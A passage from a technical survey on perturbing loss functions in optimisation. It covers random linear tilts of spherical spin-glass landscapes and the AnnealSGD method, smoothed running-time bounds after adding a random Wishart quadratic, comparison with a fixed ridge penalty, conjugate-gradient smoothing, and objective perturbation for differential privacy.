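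Below the threshold, a few unusual draws could dominate the expected number of critical points, so it does not settle what a typical landscape looks like. Belius and colleagues conjecture that the threshold is sharp. *Strong Topological Trivialization of Multi-Species Spherical Spin Glasses* (Sellke and Huang, 2023) partly supports this. It reports that, if the linear, quadratic and cubic terms are non-zero, there are with high probability exponentially many points with almost zero gradient, all far apart. Whether there are as many exact critical points remains open, but an algorithm that stops when the gradient is small can stop at any of these points.

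### The surviving minimum has a poor loss

A field at the critical strength is as large as the loss itself. From the formulas of Belius and colleagues, the tilted loss at its only minimum is −√(p + h²)·n, and the original loss there is

H = −pn/√(p + h²).

For p = 3 and h just above √3, the tilted loss at its minimiser is about −2.45n. Half of that comes from the field, so the original loss at that point is −1.22n, about 26% short of its minimum of −1.657n. The general bound on the bias of a tilt, ‖a‖ times the distance between the two minimisers, is useless here because it can be as large as √3·√n · 2√n ≈ 3.46n, which exceeds the whole range of H.

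The table gives values for p = 3. The counts below the threshold are leading-order estimates for a Gaussian field, and the curvature is the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the minimum.

| Field strength | Expected critical points, n = 1,000 | Original loss at the only minimum | Smallest curvature there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10¹⁵⁰ | several minima | |
| 1 | about 10⁸⁸ | several minima | |
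| 1.5 | about 10²⁹ | several minima | |
| 2 | 2 in the limit of large n | −1.13n | 0.015 |
| 3 | 2 in the limit of large n | −0.87n | 0.30 |

A stronger field makes the minimum better conditioned but worsens the original loss there. At strength 2, the largest curvature is about 670 times the smallest, so gradient descent is slow even though the perturbed loss has only one minimum. As the field falls to √3, the smallest curvature goes to zero.

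### Starting with a strong field and reducing it

The obvious remedy is to minimise the loss with a strong field and then weaken the field gradually. Averaging a loss over a gradually shrinking neighbourhood follows the same plan. Chaudhari and Soatto (2015), in *On the Energy Landscape of Deep Networks*, turned the gradual weakening of the field into a training method called AnnealSGD. They first argue that the classification error of a network with random, sparse weights and threshold activations is distributed like a p-spin model, after approximations that include restricting the weights to a sphere.

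AnnealSGD draws a Gaussian vector once, before training, and adds a multiple of it to every gradient. After i steps the field strength is

ν = √2·ν_c·e^(−i/(2τ₀)),

where τ₀ sets the speed of the decay. The field starts about 41% above the critical strength and crosses it after 0.69τ₀ steps.

Chaudhari and Soatto distinguish three regimes. The number of critical points is exponential in n well below ν_c and falls to two well above it. In a narrow band around ν_c, the expected number is proportional to n. They want training to benefit from this polynomial band, but its relative width is of order 1/n. For p = 3 and n = 100, the band runs from about 1.70 to 1.77. With n = 400 and τ₀ = 1,000, the field would cross a band of this kind in about ten steps. The corresponding band for local minima is wider, of order n^(−1/3).

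### Do the original minima stay in place?

Chaudhari and Soatto also state that the field hardly moves the minima. Their theorem holds ν constant as n grows. Every local minimum of the original loss then has a local minimum of the tilted loss within a distance of order n^(−1/3), measured on a sphere of radius 1, and the loss per variable at the two minima differs by at most 2ν. The proof assumes that the Hessian at the original minimum is non-singular and uses a quadratic approximation of the loss near it. Some of the proof's estimates apply only to minima whose loss is close to the global minimum.

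This cannot be true near the critical strength. For p = 3, there are about e^(0.013n) original minima, and the field's direction is independent of them. The probability that a given point has a cosine above c with a random direction is about (1 − c²)^(n/2), so it is very unlikely that any original minimum has a cosine above 0.17 with the field. But just above ν_c, the only minimum of the tilted loss has a cosine of 0.71 with the field, so it is at least 35° away from every original minimum.

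The error in the proof is in the scaling. Chaudhari and Soatto first consider a field √n times weaker, which moves the minima by a distance of order n^(−1/2). They then scale the field back up, which multiplies the displacement by √n, so it no longer shrinks as n grows. For p = 3, a first-order calculation gives a displacement of about 0.64ν times the radius for the lowest minima. A field with ν = 0.01 therefore barely moves them, but the loss still has exponentially many critical points.

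### Experiments with AnnealSGD

To illustrate the regimes, Chaudhari and Soatto ran gradient descent 20,000 times on a 3-spin model with n = 100 at each of three field strengths. With ν = 0.01, the runs ended at many separate points with values between about −1.59n and −1.54n. With ν = 3, they all ended at nearly the same point, with a value of −3.446n, close to the −3.464n that the formula of Belius and colleagues gives. With ν near √3, Chaudhari and Soatto report fewer clusters and values between −2.10n and −2.00n. The formula gives about −2.45n, a much larger gap than at ν = 3, so these runs are doubtful evidence for the polynomial regime.

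They then trained ordinary networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The errors are on validation data for MNIST and test data for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Data | Runs | Error without field | Error with annealed field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected, 16 hidden layers | MNIST | 10 | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| small convolutional | MNIST | 10 | 0.61% | 0.55% |
| larger convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 8.42% | 7.95% |

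The method gave lower errors in all three cases, but this does not show that trivialisation was the cause. Nobody knows the critical strength for these networks, or whether they have one. Chaudhari and Soatto treated ν_c as a setting to tune, using coefficient scales of 0.001 and 0.0001. In the 16-layer network, the field also enlarged gradients that would otherwise have nearly vanished in the lower layers, and this alone could explain the faster start.

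The CIFAR-10 experiment also tested noise drawn afresh at every step, with the same kind of decay. This lowered the error to 8.16%, more than half of the improvement. Keeping the direction fixed accounted for the other 0.21 percentage points. That difference is larger than the reported spread between runs, but there were only two runs. These are also test errors, whereas the theory concerns training loss. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge that their random sparse model is very different from convolutional networks, and suggest using the analysis of spin glasses for those networks "at least as a loose source of inspiration".

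### Following the minimum as the field shrinks

Above the threshold, an algorithm can provably track the minimum. Sellke and Huang start from the linear term alone, whose minimum is known, and gradually add the rest of the loss. As long as the field stays above the critical strength by a fixed margin, the Hessian at every critical point has eigenvalues bounded away from zero. A small change in the loss therefore moves the minimum only slightly, and a few steps of Newton's method recover it. Every point with a small enough gradient is also close to a true critical point, so an algorithm cannot stall far from one.

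They also prove that, in this regime and at low noise, *Langevin dynamics* (gradient descent with continuous random noise) comes close to the global minimum from any starting point, and that its distribution settles in a time of order log n. These theorems assume a quadratic term as well as a cubic one, so they cover the 3-spin model only after a small 2-spin term is added.

The guarantee ends where the smallest curvature reaches zero. For p = 3, the original loss at that point is only −1.22n, and the rest of the improvement has to come from the regime with exponentially many near-critical points. Chaudhari and Soatto analyse the number and position of critical points but not the path of the algorithm, so they do not show that annealing reaches the global minimum, or even a better minimum than ordinary training.

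Annealing also has a limit in pure p-spin models. Sellke and Huang give −2√((p − 1)/p)·n as the best value that *Lipschitz* algorithms can reach. The output of these algorithms changes by at most a constant factor times the change in the coefficients of H, and the factor does not grow with n. Gradient descent with an annealed field is Lipschitz in this sense when run for a fixed number of steps. For p = 3, the limit is −1.633n, which is 1.5% short of the global minimum. Langevin dynamics at low noise gets arbitrarily close to this value without any field.

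## Convergence speed on degenerate functions after a random quadratic is added

Even on a benign landscape, gradient descent is slow near a minimum with zero curvature. On x⁴, starting from x = 1 with step size 1/12, it reaches x ≈ √(1.5/k) after k steps. It needs about 1,500 steps to reduce the loss to 10⁻⁶ and about 1.5 million to reduce it to 10⁻¹². Adding 0.005x² makes every step shrink x by at least a fixed factor, so the perturbed loss falls to 10⁻¹² in about 9,800 steps.

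Cortild and Cartis use this effect to bound the average running times of standard optimisers on their perturbed function

f_W(x) = f(x) + (σ²/2)(x − x̃)ᵀW(x − x̃),

where x̃ is a fixed centre and W = GGᵀ/m for an n × m matrix G of independent standard Gaussians. Such a W is called a Wishart matrix. The number of columns m grows in proportion to the number of variables n, with n/m below a constant less than 1.

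### The smallest eigenvalue of the noise

Suppose that f is convex and its Hessian eigenvalues are at most L. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) proves that after N steps of size 1/L, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most L‖x₀ − x*‖²/(2N). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε steps. If the eigenvalues are also at least μ > 0, each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − μ/L, so cutting the error to ε times its initial value takes about (L/μ)·log(1/ε) steps. The ratio L/μ is the *condition number*.

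The random quadratic raises the lower bound on the curvature from 0 to σ²λ_min(W) and the upper bound from L to L + σ²λ_max(W), where λ_min and λ_max are the extreme eigenvalues. The condition number of f_W is therefore at most

κ = (L/σ² + λ_max(W))/λ_min(W).

Cortild and Cartis prove that, for large n and any convex f with smoothness L, gradient descent cuts the error on f_W to ε times its initial value in an expected number of steps of order

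(1 + L/σ²)·log(1/ε).

The proof has to show that 1/λ_min(W) has a bounded mean, since a few draws with a tiny eigenvalue could make the average infinite. The eigenvalues of GGᵀ have a known joint density, which gives

P(λ_min(GGᵀ) ≤ s) ≤ a·s^p with p = (m − n + 1)/2,

where a depends on n and m. The mean of 1/λ_min is the integral of P(λ_min ≤ 1/t) over t, which is finite when p > 1. For a square G, p is only ½ and the mean is infinite. When m exceeds n by a constant factor, p grows with n, and the mean of 1/λ_min(W) stays bounded. A Gaussian tail bound controls λ_max, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality handles the ratio of the two.

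For n/m = ¼, the extreme eigenvalues of W tend to 0.25 and 2.25, so κ tends to 4L/σ² + 9. Cortild and Cartis derive an explicit constant with 15.3 in place of the 4.

### Accelerated and Newton-type methods

The same moment bounds apply to any method whose running time depends on a power of the condition number. In the table, H bounds how fast the Hessian changes, Δ is the initial error on f, and γ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian J in a least-squares problem f = ½‖r(x)‖². The entries for Newton's method assume that the method starts at x̃, and they count the steps needed to reach an absolute error of ε. The last three rows cover certain non-convex functions.

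| Method | Functions f | Expected steps on f_W, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | convex | (1 + L/σ²)·log(1/ε) |
| Accelerated gradient descent | convex | (1 + √L/σ)·log(1/ε) |
| Conjugate gradient | convex quadratic | (1 + √L/σ)·log(1/ε) |
| Cubic-regularised Newton | convex | √H·Δ^(1/4)/σ^(3/2) + log log(σ⁶/(H²ε)) |
| Gradient descent, then cubic Newton | convex | (1 + L/σ²)·log(2 + H²(1 + L/σ²)Δ/σ⁶) + log log(σ⁶/(H²ε)) |
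| Gauss–Newton | convex least squares | (1 + L/σ²)(1 + γ²/σ²)·log(1/ε) |
| Gradient descent | non-decreasing along rays from x̃ | (1 + L/σ²)²·log(1/ε) |
| Cubic-regularised Newton | non-decreasing along rays from x̃ | (1 + L/σ²)^(3/4)·√H·Δ^(1/4)/σ^(3/2) + log log(σ⁶/(H²ε)) |
| Gauss–Newton | least squares, non-decreasing along rays from x̃ | (1 + L/σ²)²(1 + γ²/σ²)·log(1/ε) |

The double logarithm arises because Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits per step once it is close to the minimum. The perturbation guarantees that there is a region where this happens. Gauss–Newton finds its step s by solving JᵀJs = −∇f, but this equation has no unique solution when J lacks full column rank. The random quadratic adds σ²W to JᵀJ, which makes the matrix invertible.

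Cortild and Cartis compared these bounds with actual runs, averaged over 100 draws of W. For gradient descent, they used a convex function whose curvatures differ by a factor of up to about 1,000. The smoothed bound was close to the average of the classical bound over the same draws, but both were far above the actual number of steps. The same was true of conjugate gradient on a quadratic with half of its eigenvalues equal to zero. Most of this gap therefore comes from the classical bounds rather than from averaging over W. For the combination of gradient descent and Newton's method, the bound did not capture how the step count varied with σ. Gauss–Newton with a line search needed few steps even where its bound was large. On the non-convex test functions, the bounds were looser but followed the same trends as the actual step counts.

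### Non-convex functions that never fall along a ray

The non-convex theorems assume that x̃ is a global minimiser of f and that f never decreases along a ray from x̃:

(x − x̃)ᵀ∇f(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

With μ = σ²λ_min(W), the perturbed function satisfies (x − x̃)ᵀ∇f_W(x) ≥ μ‖x − x̃‖². Its gradient therefore has norm at least μ‖x − x̃‖ and is zero only at x̃. Since the error is at most ½(L + σ²λ_max(W))‖x − x̃‖², it follows that

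‖∇f_W(x)‖² ≥ 2η(f_W(x) − min f_W), where η = μ²/(L + σ²λ_max(W)).

This inequality, known as gradient domination, makes gradient descent converge as fast as it would on a strongly convex function with η in place of μ. This is why the factor 1 + L/σ² is squared.

The function x³ + ¾x⁴ meets the assumption with x̃ = −1, because its derivative is 3x²(x + 1). Adding (s/2)(x + 1)² changes the derivative to (x + 1)(3x² + s), which removes the shoulder at 0. A penalty centred at 0 would turn the shoulder into a spurious minimum. For this function, the centre must lie more than about s/12 to the left of the shoulder, but it need not be exactly −1.

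The choice of centre for the quadratic matters just as much for one of the non-convex test functions in the experiments, a sum of terms 1 − exp(−xᵢ²/2). In one variable, a quadratic with curvature 0.01 centred at 5 creates a local minimum near 5, where the original loss is almost 1, compared with its minimum of 0. The theorem therefore requires the centre to be a solution of the original problem already.

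The assumption also excludes every non-degenerate spurious minimum. If z ≠ x̃ is a critical point of f, the function (x − x̃)ᵀ∇f(x) attains its smallest possible value, 0, at z, so its gradient there must be zero. This gives ∇²f(z)(z − x̃) = 0, so z is degenerate. The assumption therefore rules out losses like (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, which has a second well. Cortild and Cartis leave open the extension to other non-convex functions.

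### A fixed penalty does at least as well

The mean of W is the identity matrix, so the natural comparison is the *ridge penalty* (σ²/2)‖x − x̃‖², which is weight decay centred at x̃. Because this penalty is not random, the condition number is always at most 1 + L/σ², for every n.

On average, random noise cannot improve on this bound. The smallest eigenvalue of W is at most the average eigenvalue, which has mean 1, so the mean of 1/λ_min(W) is at least 1 by Jensen's inequality. The ratio λ_max/λ_min is also at least 1, so the mean of κ is at least 1 + L/σ². As n/m goes to 0, W approaches the identity and the difference vanishes. The non-convex argument also works with the identity in place of W.

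Randomness helps with linear tilts because every fixed tilt leaves a degenerate critical point in some function, while a random tilt is unlikely to do so for any given function. A quadratic doesn't need to be random for this purpose, since every positive definite matrix improves the guarantee for every degenerate convex function. A ridge penalty also takes less computation to apply than a random quadratic, whose matrix W has 10¹² entries when there are a million variables.

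### The bias cancels the gain

In the x⁴ example, the added quadratic is centred at the solution. If we centre it at 1 instead, the perturbed minimum moves to x ≈ 0.13, where x⁴ is about 0.00028. Running gradient descent longer on the perturbed function gets no closer to the original minimum than this, whereas unperturbed gradient descent reaches the same loss in about 90 steps.

For a general convex f, let D be the distance from the centre x̃ to a minimiser x*. The perturbation bias is at most (σ²/2)(x* − x̃)ᵀW(x* − x̃), with mean σ²D²/2. To keep the total error on f near ε, we therefore take σ² = ε/D² and minimise f_W to within ε/2. The factor L/σ² then becomes LD²/ε, and the step count is of order

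(LD²/ε)·log(LD²/ε).

Without any perturbation, gradient descent from x̃ needs at most LD²/(2ε) steps. Chewi does the same calculation for a fixed ridge penalty, a standard way to turn algorithms for strongly convex functions into algorithms for convex ones.

The next table gives the resulting upper bounds for L = 1, D = 10 and a fixed ridge penalty when the algorithm starts at the centre.

| Total error ε on f | σ² | Steps with penalty | Steps without penalty |
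|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 465 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 6,900 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.15 million | 50,000 |

Allen-Zhu and Hazan (2016), in *Optimal Black-Box Reductions Between Optimization Objectives*, avoid the logarithmic factor by halving the ridge penalty each time the solver cuts the error by a factor of four. With gradient descent as the solver, each round takes about twice as many steps as the one before, so the last round dominates. The total is of order LD²/ε, which only matches the bound for unperturbed gradient descent. The bias also vanishes as the penalty shrinks.

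Accelerated methods need fewer steps, but adding a random quadratic cannot make them faster in the worst case either. Chewi proves that for any method that moves only along combinations of the gradients it has seen, some convex quadratic in many variables requires at least on the order of √(LD²/ε) steps. According to *Lower Bound for Randomized First Order Convex Optimization* (2017), such bounds extend to randomised algorithms in higher dimensions. Computing the gradient of the added quadratic requires no information about f, so running a gradient method on f_W is a randomised algorithm for f. The bound therefore applies to it.

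The lower bound also shows that the factor √L/σ for accelerated gradient descent is essentially the best possible. If a smaller power of 1/σ were enough, setting σ² = ε/D² would give an algorithm faster than the lower bound allows.

### When the noise is already in the problem

If the perturbed problem is the one we want to solve, there is no bias to subtract. Menon and Trogdon (2016), in *Smoothed Analysis for the Conjugate Gradient Algorithm*, study this setting for linear systems Ax = b, where A is a positive semidefinite N × N matrix of norm at most 1. They add σ²H, where H is a complex Wishart matrix scaled to a norm of about 1. Its Gaussian factor has N rows and only about N^g more columns than rows, for some g between 0 and ½. The expected number of conjugate-gradient steps is then at most of order

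N^(1−g)·√(1 + 1/σ²),

up to a logarithmic factor. In exact arithmetic the method always finishes within N steps, so this is an improvement for large N.

Cortild and Cartis point out that their own bound does not depend on the dimension. This independence comes from the choice of noise. With N^g extra columns, the smallest eigenvalue of H shrinks like N^(2g−2), and the square root of the condition number grows like N^(1−g). When the number of extra columns is proportional to N, the smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero. Menon and Trogdon expect their bound to hold up to g = 1, where the power of N disappears.

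The experiments also showed speed-ups that the theorem does not predict. For the discrete Laplacian on a square grid with N points, a matrix used to solve heat and diffusion problems numerically, the number of steps grew like √N without noise but only like N^(1/4) with σ = 0.1. However, noise of this size changes the solution. On a 100 × 100 grid, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0019 and the noise adds about 0.0025 in the corresponding direction, so the smoothest component of the solution shrinks by more than half.

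It is also unclear where positive definite noise would come from in practice. Measurement errors in the entries of A raise some eigenvalues and lower others, and if A is singular, even a tiny error can produce a negative eigenvalue, leaving the quadratic with no minimum. Menon and Trogdon use positive definite noise to keep the method well defined, and say they have not considered whether it models real perturbations well. One natural source would be additional data, since the term Cortild and Cartis add equals a weighted squared error on m training examples with Gaussian inputs and labels generated by the linear model x̃.

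### Noise added for privacy

One reason to add the noise deliberately is privacy. A training method is *differentially private* if replacing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of its output. More precisely, after the replacement, the probability of any set of outputs is at most e^τ times what it was before, plus a small constant, where τ is the privacy budget. A fixed ridge penalty cannot provide this, because the output would still be a deterministic function of the data.

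In *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, Cortild and Cartis (2026) obtain privacy for convex losses by adding a random quadratic and a random linear tilt. If the solver is inexact, they also add Gaussian noise to the output. Earlier methods combine a random tilt with a fixed ridge penalty and need the gradient of each record's loss to be bounded everywhere. The new method only needs the gradients for different records to be close to each other at one known point. In experiments on linear regression with an ℓ₁ penalty, the earlier method's error grew with the diameter of the allowed parameter region, while the new method's error stayed stable.

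The noise required for privacy is large enough to make the problem well conditioned. Suppose each record's loss has smoothness L and a Hessian of rank 1, as in linear regression, and the random quadratic uses a share τ₁ of the privacy budget. The privacy theorem then requires enough noise that, with high probability, the training loss has curvature of at least 16L/τ₁ in every direction. The sum over N records has smoothness at most NL, so the condition number is at most Nτ₁/16 plus the condition number of W. For 10,000 records and τ₁ = 0.5, the first term is about 312. If W is well conditioned, gradient descent can then solve the private problem to high accuracy in a few thousand steps.

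The perturbation still reduces accuracy, but here that loss is needed for privacy. For an exact solver, if the distance from the known point to the solution stays bounded, the bound on the expected increase in total training loss does not grow with the number of records N, so the bound on the increase per record falls as 1/N.

The privacy experiments used a stochastic solver that can handle constraints and non-smooth penalties. Cortild and Cartis prove their running-time theorems only for deterministic algorithms and leave the analysis of this solver open.
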